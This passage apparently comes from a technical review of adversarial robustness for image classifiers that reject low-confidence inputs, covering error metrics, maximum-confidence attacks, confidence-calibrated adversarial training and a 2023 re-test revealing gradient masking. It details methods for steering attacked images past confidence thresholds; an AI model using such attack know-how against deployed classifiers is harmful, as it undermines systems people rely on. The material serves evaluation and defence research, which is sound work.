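| Robust error with detection | 409/1,000 = 40.9% | On how many images does the system either fail to give the right answer when clean or give a wrong one under attack? |
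| Attack success on correct images | 303/900 = 33.7% | How often can the attacker get a wrong answer accepted where the network had the right one? |

All four figures describe the same system facing the same attacker. If four papers each used a different one of these definitions of error to evaluate a different system, ranking the systems by reported error rate would reflect the differences in definition rather than in robustness.

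*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) instead reports accuracy on the accepted inputs, with the threshold at 95% TPR. It compares rejecting inputs by the usual confidence with rejecting them by the probability that the network gives to the true class. The second is an ideal that no deployed system could use, since it requires knowing the answer. If a network is always about 95% confident, the true class has a probability of about 0.95 when the network is right and at most about 0.05 when it is wrong, so a threshold between the two separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the accepted inputs would then be 100% even if the network got nine out of ten attacked images wrong, because all nine would be rejected.

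*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a "system robust accuracy" for a classifier with a separate detector. In one test the classifier alone was right on 55.88% of attacked images, and the detector raised the system's score to 83.08%. The paper also estimates this score by assuming that the detector works equally well on the images that the classifier gets right and wrong. The detector caught 73.03% of attacks, which gives

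$$0.5588+(1-0.5588)\times 0.7303=0.881.$$

The measured score was 5 points lower than the estimate. For two less robust classifiers it was 3 and 6 points higher, so separate results for a classifier and a detector do not determine how well they work together. The estimate also does not penalize flagging clean images, so a detector that flagged everything would bring it to 100%. For this reason, 83.08% cannot be compared directly with the robust accuracies with detection of 28% to 50% in the earlier table.

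Some scores do not depend on a particular threshold. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 by the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, which averages the share of all inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong as the threshold varies. Under attack, two of the existing methods with the highest accuracy did comparatively poorly on this score. Another method with lower accuracy had the best score on clean and attacked images combined. This average has the same drawback as the area under the ROC curve.

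### Converting one score into another

Tramèr wanted to compare published detectors, and most had not reported a robust error with detection. He used an upper bound,

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}+R(f),$$

where FPR is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, FNR is the share of attacked inputs that it misses, and $R(f)$ is the classifier's error on clean inputs. Unlike Stutz and colleagues, he counts attacked inputs as the positives. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, with a clean error of 5%, an FNR of at most 19% and an FPR of at most 20%, the robust error with detection is at most 44%. The bound relies on the reported FNR and is only as good as the attack behind it.

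Tramèr calls the bound quite pessimistic because it can count the same image more than once. In the invented example, the system rejects 6.9% of clean images, the network misclassifies 10%, and the attacker gets past the threshold on 303 correctly classified images, or 30.3% of the total. These add up to 47.2%, but the true value is 40.9%. The sum counts 63 images twice, of which 60 are both misclassified and rejected, and 3 are correctly classified images that the system rejects when clean and gets wrong under attack. Many detector papers compute the FNR only over attacks that changed the label. Here that would be 303 out of 500, or 60.6%, and the bound would rise to 77.5%. An AUC alone isn't enough to compute the bound, since it doesn't give the pair of error rates at any one threshold.

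Even a correct conversion doesn't make two evaluations comparable. Stutz and colleagues measured a thresholded robust error of 59.9% for a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained on attacked images only. Chen and colleagues measured a robust error with detection of 50.0% for a similar network with a confidence threshold. The choice of error measure cannot explain the lower figure, because robust error with detection is never lower than thresholded robust error on the same images. The evaluations also differ in training details, attacks and TPR (99% in the first, 95% in the second).

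## Why attacks that aim for high confidence pass the threshold

These error rates depend on what the attacker searches for. A threshold at 99% TPR stops an attack only if the attacked image scores lower than nearly all correctly classified clean images. Standard attacks sometimes produce scores this low by accident. Attackers who search for confident mistakes usually find images that score above the threshold, unless the network's training has made such mistakes rare.

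### What clean images leave open

The threshold protects an image only if no permitted perturbation produces a wrong answer with a confidence of at least τ. Clean images determine τ, but they cannot show whether this condition holds. Suppose two networks give identical outputs on every clean image, and so have the same clean accuracy, τ and TPR. On any perturbed image, one network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, so the threshold stops every attack, while the other gives some wrong class a probability of 0.99, so the threshold stops none.

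This argument implies that any protection has to come from how the network behaves on perturbed inputs, but it does not prove that every thresholded classifier fails. Systems differ widely in how they behave on such inputs. *JevBreak* (2026) tested seven AI decision systems with a fixed threshold of 0.85 and found that attackers could steer at most 4.9% of confident decisions past the threshold on four of the systems, but nearly 90% on another.

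Ordinary training offers almost no protection. With τ at 99% TPR, Stutz and colleagues measured thresholded robust errors of 100% for an ordinary network on MNIST and 99.9% for one on SVHN, similar to the result on CIFAR-10. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2017) tested a much higher threshold, 0.99, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The attacker could change each pixel value by only 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. The threshold rejected 7.4% of the clean images that the network classified correctly, but lowered the attacker's success rate only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

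### What the attacker's search maximises

With two classes, lowering the true class's probability, as standard PGD does, is the same as raising the probability of the wrong one. With ten classes, the probability that the true class loses may spread over nine others, and the winner may have little of it. Suppose the budget around a picture of a cat contains these two perturbed versions:

| Version | Cat (true) | Dog | Deer | Other seven classes together | Cross-entropy loss |
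|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 4.6 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.3 |

PGD prefers version A, because its loss is higher. If τ is 0.6, the system rejects A but would have accepted B as a dog. A maximum-confidence attack finds B because it solves a different problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\;p_k(x+\delta)$$

A researcher who tests only with standard PGD records a successful rejection on this image, even though the system would have answered wrongly if an attacker had submitted B. Such a test overstates the defence's robustness, and the overstatement grows with the number of images on which the two objectives produce different adversarial inputs.

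A search can also miss confident mistakes by stopping too soon. If it ends as soon as the label changes, the image has usually only just crossed the boundary between two classes. Those classes then have nearly equal probabilities, so neither can be much above one half.

Results in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) fit this explanation. The researchers attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and with Square Attack, a black-box method that alters the image at random until the label changes. They measured how well confidence separated correctly classified clean images from misclassified attacked ones. The average AUC was 0.84 for Square Attack and 0.52 for PGD, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers treat this as a difference between black-box and white-box attacks, but the stopping rule may account for much of it. Testing these networks only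 with Square Attack would have made confidence look like a fairly good detector.

### A linear classifier with two classes

In a linear model, a low threshold makes the attacker's task only slightly harder. The classifier computes the log-odds of one class against the other as $z(x) = w\cdot x + b$. An image's margin $m$ is the log-odds of its true class, so $m$ is positive when the classifier is right. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|m|})$.

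A perturbation $\delta$ changes the log-odds by $w\cdot\delta$. If the attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is to move each one by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts the true class. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, this lowers the margin of any image by

$$S = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Let $q$ be the margin that corresponds to the threshold, so that 1% of correctly classified clean images have margins below $q$ and $\tau = 1/(1+e^{-q})$. After the attack the true class has log-odds $m-S$, and the wrong class has $S-m$. The label changes when

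$$S > m,$$

and the system accepts the wrong label when

$$S \ge m + q.$$

When the classifier labels an image with 98% confidence ($m=4$) and the threshold is at $q=0.2$ (τ of about 0.55), the attacker needs a shift of 4.2 instead of 4. If a change of 8/255 per pixel is just enough to flip the label, a change of 8.4/255 also gets the wrong label accepted.

The system rejects the attacked image only when the shift is between 3.8 and 4.2. It accepts the image with the right label below that range and with the wrong label above it. Increasing the perturbation therefore makes rejection more likely at first, then less likely.

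Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, saw the same rise and fall in a more elaborate system. Their defence takes the outputs of three layers of a network and trains a separate classifier on each. Another classifier combines the results into one score per class, and the system rejects an image if its highest score is too low. These classifiers are support vector machines of a kind whose scores fall as an input moves away from the training data. The researchers set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images and attacked the system by minimising

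$$s_y(x') - \max_{k\neq y} s_k(x'),$$

where $s_k$ is the score of class $k$ and the reject option is not among the classes. Sotgiu and his co-authors call this a maximum-confidence attack, although it also rewards a low score for the true class. (If the scores were probabilities and the most confident available mistake had confidence 0.99, the attack would find one with at least 0.98.) They warn that an attack unaware of the defence tends to end up in the reject region.

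On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small perturbations moved the images away from all the training classes, and the system rejected more of them. Larger perturbations made the images indistinguishable from training examples of another class, and the system accepted them. The system still did better than an undefended network, and slightly better than a version that used only the last layer.

### Stricter true-positive rates and rescaled confidences

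In the linear model the threshold protects only images with margins between $S-q$ and $S$. How many there are depends on the data. Suppose the margins of all clean images follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The classifier is then right on about 94.5% of them, and a threshold at 99% TPR gives $q=0.2$ as before. For an attacker with $S=4$, the results at different TPRs are:

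| TPR | Margin at the threshold, $q$ | Shift needed for an image with $m=4$ | Correctly classified images that the attacker can get accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | – | 4.00 | 47.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 46.7% |
| 99% | 0.20 | 4.20 | 43.7% |
| 95% | 0.83 | 4.83 | 33.4% |

A higher TPR target makes the threshold reject fewer clean images, but also fewer attacked ones. A researcher who raises the target from 95% to 99.9%, perhaps to show that the defence rejects almost no clean images, loses nearly all of its benefit. A larger attack budget also makes the threshold less effective. With $S=8$, the attacker succeeds on 94.2% of the correctly classified images without a threshold and on 93.2% with one at 99% TPR.

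Rescaling the confidences does not change any of these figures. Halving all the log-odds also halves $m$, $q$ and $S$, so the condition $S\ge m+q$ holds for exactly the same images. The same is true of any strictly increasing function of the confidence, because the threshold is set from the ranking of the clean images and moves with their confidences. Recalibrating a network in this way, so that its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time on clean data, may make its confidences more useful, but it does not make the threshold harder to pass.

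Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. With more than two classes, this is not a pure rescaling of confidence, because it can change the ranking of two images whose remaining probability is spread differently over the other classes. The set of rejected images may then change slightly. Rescaling can also cause gradient masking by pushing confidences so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradients to zero.

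The linear model is pessimistic in that its confidence in the wrong class keeps rising as the attacker moves the input further past the boundary. A neural network's confidence can level off or fall there, and training can encourage this.

### One search for every threshold

Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot built an evaluation method around confident mistakes in a 2018 manuscript, *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models*. For each wrong class, their MaxConfidence attack uses any targeted attack, such as PGD, to search for the perturbation that gives that class the highest probability. It then keeps the most confident result. On CIFAR-10 this requires nine searches per image. Stutz and his co-authors instead maximise over all the wrong classes in a single search, which takes less compute but may settle on a class whose probability is easy to raise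 at first but peaks lower than another's.

According to CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation of a code library that includes the attack, MaxConfidence gives the optimal failure rate for every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying search is optimal. The failure rate is the share of attacked images that the system accepts with a wrong label. The reason is short. Let

$$c^*(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x+\delta)$$

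be the highest probability that any wrong class can reach within the budget. If $c^*(x)$ is below τ, no permitted version of the image can get an accepted wrong answer. If $c^*(x)$ is at least τ, and τ is above 0.5, the wrong class has more than half the probability. It is therefore the predicted class, and the system accepts it. The attacker succeeds exactly when $c^*(x)\ge\tau$, so the failure rate on $N$ images is

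$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[c^*(x_n)\ge\tau].$$

The search for $c^*$ does not use the threshold, so a researcher can run the attack once, store the confidences and compute the failure rate for any τ. If the search finds values of 0.99, 0.93, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.52 for five images, the attacker succeeds on four of them at τ = 0.55, three at 0.7 and two at 0.9. Results from an attack that stops when the label changes cannot be reused this way, because an image left at 0.55 might have reached 0.95 if the attack had continued.

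For the same reason, the attacker does not need to know τ. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes an exception for an attacker with many images and limited computing time, who can use τ to stop working on images whose confidence already exceeds it and spend the remaining time on the others.

The argument does not hold for thresholds below 0.5. The perturbation that gives a wrong class its highest probability, say 0.45, might leave the true class at 0.50, and the system would answer correctly. Another perturbation might give the wrong class only 0.40 and the true class 0.30. With τ at 0.35, the attacker succeeds with the second perturbation, but MaxConfidence returns the first, which fails. This can matter in practice because the 99% TPR threshold for one of the adversarially trained SVHN networks was 0.27. At such thresholds the attack has to maximise confidence only over perturbations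 that change the label.

The other condition, an optimal search, is hard to meet for a neural network. PGD can get stuck before reaching $c^*$, so the confidences it finds are lower bounds on $c^*$, and the failure rate computed from them is also a lower bound.

### Success–failure curves

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot plot the results as a success–failure curve, with one point for each threshold. The vertical axis shows the success rate, which is the share of clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly. The horizontal axis shows the failure rate under attack. A good system's curve is close to the upper left corner.

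The invented test set of 1,000 images in the previous section gives two such points. Without a threshold, the success rate is 90% and the failure rate is 60%. At 99% TPR, they are 89.1% and 36.3%. A ROC curve depends only on which images the system accepts, so accepting a clean image would count in the system's favour even if the label were wrong, whereas on a success–failure curve the wrong label lowers the success rate.

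The curve is only as reliable as the attack search used to produce it. Goodfellow drew several curves for a single MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3 per pixel. A 1,000-step PGD search produced a worse curve for the network than a 40-step search. Taking the most confident result for each image from these two searches and random noise made the curve slightly worse, and repeating the searches from new starting points made it worse still. Goodfellow recommends publishing only the curve from the strongest combined attack, because the others suggest that the network does as well as its most flattering curve.

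Low error on MNIST also does not imply low error on harder images. With τ at 99% TPR, the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images had thresholded robust errors of 1.7% on MNIST, 56.0% on SVHN and 62.7% on CIFAR-10. Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the MNIST error to 100%.

### Why adversarial training might make confidence informative

Wu and his co-authors give a theoretical reason to expect fewer confident mistakes after adversarial training. Let $\rho$ be the network's average loss when each image receives its most damaging permitted perturbation. This is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise. If some perturbation gives a wrong class a probability of at least $p$, the true class has at most $1-p$, so the cross-entropy loss on that image is at least $-\ln(1-p)$. Only a limited share of images can have a loss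 that high without pushing the average above $\rho$. By Markov's inequality,

$$P(\text{some wrong class can reach } p)\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, an attack can cause a mistake with confidence 0.99 on at most 10.9% of images, and with confidence 0.9 on at most 21.7%. Training that is only moderately successful against mistakes in general therefore still limits the very confident ones.

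The bound is much less helpful at thresholds set from clean data. With the same $\rho$, it allows accepted mistakes on up to 62.6% of images at τ = 0.55, and at τ = 0.27 it gives 159%, which is no restriction. Adversarial training tends to lower a network's confidence on clean images as well, so a 99% TPR target requires a low τ, where the bound guarantees little. The bound also requires the true worst-case loss on new images, which PGD can only underestimate.

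Against ordinary attacks, rejecting low-confidence inputs looks promising for adversarially trained networks. Grabinski and her co-authors compared 71 such networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks that they trained on the same architectures. The ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and under PGD they were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in general, and especially when wrong. Their average AUC for telling correctly classified clean images from successful PGD attacks was 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on CIFAR-100, against 0.52 and 0.53 for the ordinary networks. The researchers conclude that the confidence of a robust network can serve as a defence.

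However, their PGD attack did not aim for high confidence, while the one Wu and colleagues used did. They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that an adversarially trained network had classified correctly. For each image, they ran PGD towards every wrong class from ten random starting points and kept the most confident mistake. The network had been trained with a budget of about 0.03.

| Largest change per pixel | Attack success without rejection | Success at a threshold of 0.90 (correct clean images kept) | Success at a threshold of 0.99 (correct clean images kept) |
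|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% (86.7%) | 0.0% (72.6%) |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% (89.6%) | 0.3% (75.9%) |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% (90.0%) | 3.8% (75.4%) |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% (90.0%) | 16.0% (76.5%) |

For small perturbations, confidence is a useful signal even against this attacker. A threshold of 0.90 stops four out of five successful attacks at a perturbation size of 0.010, but only one in seven at 0.030. Wu and his co-authors say that the network's confidence "loses control" near that boundary.

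These thresholds also reject far more clean images than a 99% TPR target would allow. A threshold at 99% TPR would have to be lower than 0.90, so it would accept every input that a threshold of 0.90 accepts. At the 0.030 budget, it could therefore have reduced the attacker's success by at most 5 percentage points, from 34.7% to 29.7%.

The same figures also limit the AUC. At 0.030, the three thresholds that Wu and his co-authors tested let through 86%, 77% and 46% of the successful attacks while keeping 90%, 86% and 76.5% of the correct clean images. No ROC curve through those points can have an area above 0.84, and joining them with straight lines gives about 0.64. Grabinski's average is higher, at 0.92. The difference in attack objective would produce a gap in this direction, but the networks also differ, and most of Grabinski's are newer.

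Even an attack that searches for confident mistakes can miss most of them. In a separate test at the 0.030 budget, Wu and his co-authors used a modified version of an attack by Carlini and Wagner and found mistakes with a confidence of at least 0.9 on 26 of 300 random images, or 8.7%. They calculated with 90% certainty that at most 18.7% of images had such mistakes. Their own PGD attack then found them on 29.7% of the correctly classified images, which is about 26% of all images for a network that is right 87% of the time. Their calculation allowed for the small sample, but they assumed that an image had no confident mistake whenever the first attack failed to find one.

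Results from Stutz and his co-authors suggest that confident mistakes on adversarially trained networks are not hard to find with the right objective. On SVHN, the most confident attacked images scored only slightly lower than clean ones. One maximum-confidence search per image gave a thresholded robust error of 52.1%, and combining seven attacks with 84 restarts raised it only to 56.0%. (Networks trained specifically to have low confidence under attack need many more restarts.)

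Wu and his co-authors suspect that adversarial training is too strict in requiring the right answer everywhere within 0.03 of an image, a region that includes images with almost random noise added. They suggest requiring the right answer only in a smaller region, perhaps within 0.01, and training the network to have low confidence outside it.

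## Models trained to be unsure about attacked inputs

Wu and colleagues suggested training a network to have low confidence outside a small region around each image. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2020, is similar. In the original tests, it beat ordinary adversarial training against most attacks, often by a wide margin. In 2023, a stronger attack that limits the change to each pixel removed that advantage on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST.

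### A label that fades with distance

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. Each image in the other half goes through four steps:

1. A 40-iteration search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that gives some wrong class the highest probability, which is the maximum-confidence objective of the previous section.
2. The algorithm compares the size of $\delta$ with the budget $\varepsilon$ and computes a weight,
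$$\lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\Big(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$
3. It mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes,
$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},$$
where $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters to bring the output on the attacked image closer to this mixed label.

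The exponent $\rho$ determines how fast the true label fades. With $\rho=10$, the value that Stutz and colleagues chose, and ten classes, the targets are:

| Size of the perturbation, as a share of the budget | Target for the true class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
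| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The target is nearly uniform from half the budget onwards. The researchers wanted this steep drop because it leaves the network's output almost flat near the edge of the budget, so training does not encourage the network to become confident again beyond it. The steep drop also teaches the network to reject very small perturbations, a drawback discussed in a later section. The researchers tried values of $\rho$ from 1 to 12. The thresholded robust error ranged from 32.8% to 44.2% on SVHN, where $\rho=6$ did best, and from 63.0% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. They kept $\rho=10$ because it worked better against types of attack not used in training.

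A small example in the paper explains why this training might also reduce accuracy on clean images less. Suppose the data are two points, exactly $\varepsilon$ apart, with different labels. In adversarial training, the target is the first label everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the first point and the second label everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the second, and these targets conflict. The model does best by giving both points the more common label, so if 30% of the data lie at one point and 70% at the other, the error is 30%. In calibrated training, the target at distance $\varepsilon$ is only uncertainty, so the clean half of the batch determines the label at each point and the error is zero.

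The networks behaved as expected from the example. Without a threshold, the calibrated network misclassified 10.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.6% for the network trained adversarially on an equal mix of clean and attacked images and 8.3% for an ordinary network.

### The original results

Stutz and colleagues tested their method more thoroughly than was usual at the time. For each way of measuring a perturbation, they ran seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and up to 5,000 iterations. Two were forms of PGD, the standard one and one that seeks high confidence. The other five used only the network's outputs, and nearly all of these also sought high confidence. For each image, the researchers kept the most confident wrong answer from any run.

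They also added backtracking to PGD. The attack keeps a step only if it raises the confidence in a wrong class. Otherwise it goes back and reduces the step size. This stopped the search from oscillating and helped it find more confident mistakes in the same number of iterations.

The table gives the thresholded robust error at 99% TPR, in percent, for the network adversarially trained on the equal mix (AT) and the calibrated network (CCAT). Both were trained against only the first type of attack.

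| Attack | MNIST, AT | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change per pixel, training budget | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Change per pixel, larger budget | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$) | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Sum of all changes ($L_1$) | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
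| Number of pixels changed ($L_0$) | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Any change to a narrow border | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The training budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets, and the larger budgets were 0.4 and 0.06, respectively. An undefended network had at least 78.7% error in every row.

Against the attack used in training, the calibrated network was clearly better than the adversarially trained one on SVHN and somewhat worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its main advantage was against unfamiliar attacks. At double the budget on SVHN, its error rose to 53.1%, while the adversarially trained network's rose to 88.4%. Letting the attacker choose among all the unfamiliar attacks raised the error of both networks. The calibrated network's error was then 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained network's was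 more than 99% on all three.

Even in the original paper, the calibrated network's results were weakest on CIFAR-10. A network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had an error of 43.5% at the training budget. But it had 46.1 million weights, compared with 4.3 million for the calibrated network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

### A defence that depends on the threshold

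Calibrated training does little to stop an attacker from changing the label. Stutz and colleagues ran their confidence-seeking PGD against both kinds of network and computed the error with and without a threshold:

| Network | SVHN, no threshold | SVHN, 99% TPR | CIFAR-10, no threshold | CIFAR-10, 99% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, equal mix | 56.9% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 91.0% | 38.5% | 95.0% | 63.0% |

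The threshold accounts for nearly all of the calibrated network's robustness but hardly matters for the adversarially trained network. The calibrated network has learned to give attacked images a nearly uniform output, so any class may get the highest probability. The reported error therefore depends on how well the attack raises that probability from about 0.1 to the threshold, which was 0.40 on CIFAR-10, 0.60 on SVHN and 0.85 on MNIST.

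Standard PGD is almost useless for testing these models. On CIFAR-10 it changed the label of every image, but the thresholded robust error was only 9.8% because nearly all the wrong answers had low confidence. The researchers knew this and designed their attacks to look for confident mistakes, but it was harder to tell whether those attacks found all the ones that existed.

### Signs that the search was failing

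The paper's own experiments give reasons for doubt. In one, the researchers varied the length of the confidence-seeking search on SVHN, with a single start per image:

| Search | Error, adversarial training | Error, calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 iterations from the clean image | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 iterations from the clean image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 iterations from the clean image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
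| 2,000 iterations from the clean image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 iterations from a random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| 300 iterations from the clean image, no backtracking | 38.1% | 2.6% |

A 200-iteration search finds most of the errors that a longer search finds in the adversarially trained network, and the starting point hardly matters. In the calibrated network, 200 iterations find about a fifth of the errors that 1,000 find, and even 2,000 find very few when the search starts from a random point. A researcher who stopped at 200 iterations, already more than many evaluations use, would have reported an error of 5% for the calibrated network.

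The error then levels off between 1,000 and 2,000 iterations, even though each run still misses many successful attacks. On SVHN, the best single run found an error of 23.6% and the second best only 13.7%, but combining all the attacks and restarts raised it to 39.1% because different runs succeeded on different images. Another 84 restarts, or an eighth kind of attack, might have raised the error further.

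On CIFAR-10 at the larger budget, the black-box attacks together reached an error of 87.4%, compared with 72.6% for the white-box gradient search for high confidence. A white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks, so the gradient search must have missed mistakes that the black-box attacks found.

The absence of this sign proves little, however. On SVHN at the same budget, the black-box attacks reached only 7.2% and the white-box search reached 45.2%, as expected from a sound evaluation, but the calibrated network had many more confident mistakes than either had found.

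### Harder to attack, or gradient masking

Stutz and colleagues saw the difficulty of attacking their network as an advantage of the method, since the network was harder to "crack" than an adversarially trained one. They attributed this to the shape of the objective. Along an attack direction, an adversarially trained network's confidence shifts fairly directly from one class to another. The calibrated network's confidence quickly falls towards uniform and usually stays there, so an attack needs more iterations, momentum and backtracking to find a point where it rises again.

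The other interpretation is gradient masking, where the search misses mistakes that exist. Serban (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describes it as a common effect of defences that shrink gradients during training or build models without useful gradients. In one of the survey's examples, networks with binary weights and activations sometimes appear more robust than full-precision networks because they mask their gradients more.

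Calibrated training makes this reading plausible because it is designed to produce flat regions. The random starts in the experiment had sizes drawn uniformly between zero and the full budget. With $\rho=10$, nearly two-thirds of them lie where the target for the true class is below 0.11. If the network has learned its targets well, a search that begins there has almost no slope to follow. A search from the clean image starts on a slope, which may be why that start worked so much better on SVHN.

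The two readings fit the same measurements but differ on whether the remaining 60.9% of SVHN images in the original test had no accepted wrong answer within the budget or had one that nobody had found. Robust error includes accepted wrong answers that nobody has found, so only the first would count as robustness. Making them hard to find may still help somewhat against an attacker with little computing power, but only until somebody publishes a better search.

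Gradient searches can also fail on adversarially trained networks. On MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 3, the two forms of PGD gave thresholded robust errors of 0.2% and 11.5% for the network trained on the equal mix. The black-box attacks gave 80.1%, so using several kinds of attack corrected the result. For the calibrated network under the same budget, every attack gave 0.2%, which could mean that the network was robust or that every search failed.

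### The 2023 re-test

Chen and colleagues trained calibrated networks according to the original instructions and attacked them with a new search. Like the original search, it looks for a confident mistake, but it differs in three ways. It targets each wrong class in turn, as MaxConfidence does. It tries three step sizes (0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 on SVHN and CIFAR-10), whereas the original began at 0.001 and could only go lower. It also takes each step whether or not the confidence has risen, and records the best point visited.

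The last two differences probably matter most on a flat surface. A search with steps of 0.001 needs at least 30 of them to get from the clean image to the edge of a 0.03 budget, while a search with steps of 0.01 can get there in three. Backtracking also forbids any step that lowers the confidence, so the search cannot cross a dip to reach a peak on the other side. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much each change contributed, and their attack also took more gradient steps per image, at least 27,000 against about 10,000 for the backtracking attack they ran for comparison. But running the original search for longer seems unlikely to explain the difference, because doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 iterations had raised the error by only half a percentage point.

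They reported robust accuracy with detection at their usual thresholds (99% TPR on MNIST and 95% on the other two datasets). The table also shows an upper bound on this accuracy in the original evaluation at the same TPR. The bound is 100% minus the thresholded robust error, because the robust error with detection is always at least as high as the thresholded robust error.

| Dataset and budget | Calibrated: original evaluation, at most | Calibrated: backtracking attack alone | Calibrated: new attack | Adversarial training with a threshold |
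|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.6% | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 88.1% | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 63.5% | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 57.8% | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.0% | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

In every row, the new attack found many mistakes that the backtracking attack had missed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 27.7% at the training budget and from 38.2% to 8.8% at the larger one. This is strong evidence for gradient masking, because only the search had changed, while the networks, thresholds and permitted perturbations were the same.

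On CIFAR-10 at the larger budget, the re-test lowers the published upper bound on accuracy only from 10.7% to 8.8%. Stutz and colleagues had obtained the 10.7% bound with seven attacks, including black-box attacks that found adversarial inputs the gradient search missed, and their paper acknowledged that the method struggled in this setting. The larger fall, from 38.2% to 8.8%, is relative to the original result for the backtracking attack alone, which was one of the seven.

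The serious correction concerns SVHN. At twice the perturbation budget used in training, the original evaluation allowed for an accuracy of up to 57.8%, but the new attack reduced it to 9.1%. The two evaluations used different scores, but these can differ by no more than the clean rejection rate of 7.7%. The networks also came from separate training runs, and the budgets differed slightly (16/255 is about 0.063, not 0.06), but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap of almost 50 points. SVHN had been the clearest success of calibrated training against larger perturbations of natural images. In the re-test, calibrated training did no better on SVHN than adversarial training at either budget.

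For the calibrated network on SVHN at the larger budget, the paper reports 9.1% in its comparison of the two attacks and 5.5% in its comparison of all the defences. The second comparison also includes AutoAttack, which may have succeeded on more images, but the other five figures for this defence are the same in both comparisons, and the paper does not explain the difference. Adversarial training with a threshold does better than either value, at 11.8%.

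Part of the original claim held on MNIST. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the calibrated network kept an accuracy of 75.5%, while adversarial training fell to zero with or without a threshold. The calibrated network had gained some robustness from training with a budget of 0.3 that carried over to 0.4. The new attack still lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points, and another attack might lower it further, so 75.5% is best read as an upper limit.

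### What the re-test left open

Chen and colleagues limited the change per pixel in all their attacks, so they did not re-test the $L_2$, $L_1$ and $L_0$ results or the changes to the border, where the calibrated network had its largest leads. Those results still depend on the original searches, and there are reasons to distrust those searches. Stutz and colleagues found the step size, which the re-test varied, much harder to tune for $L_1$ and $L_0$ attacks, and noted that PGD under $L_0$ easily gets stuck.

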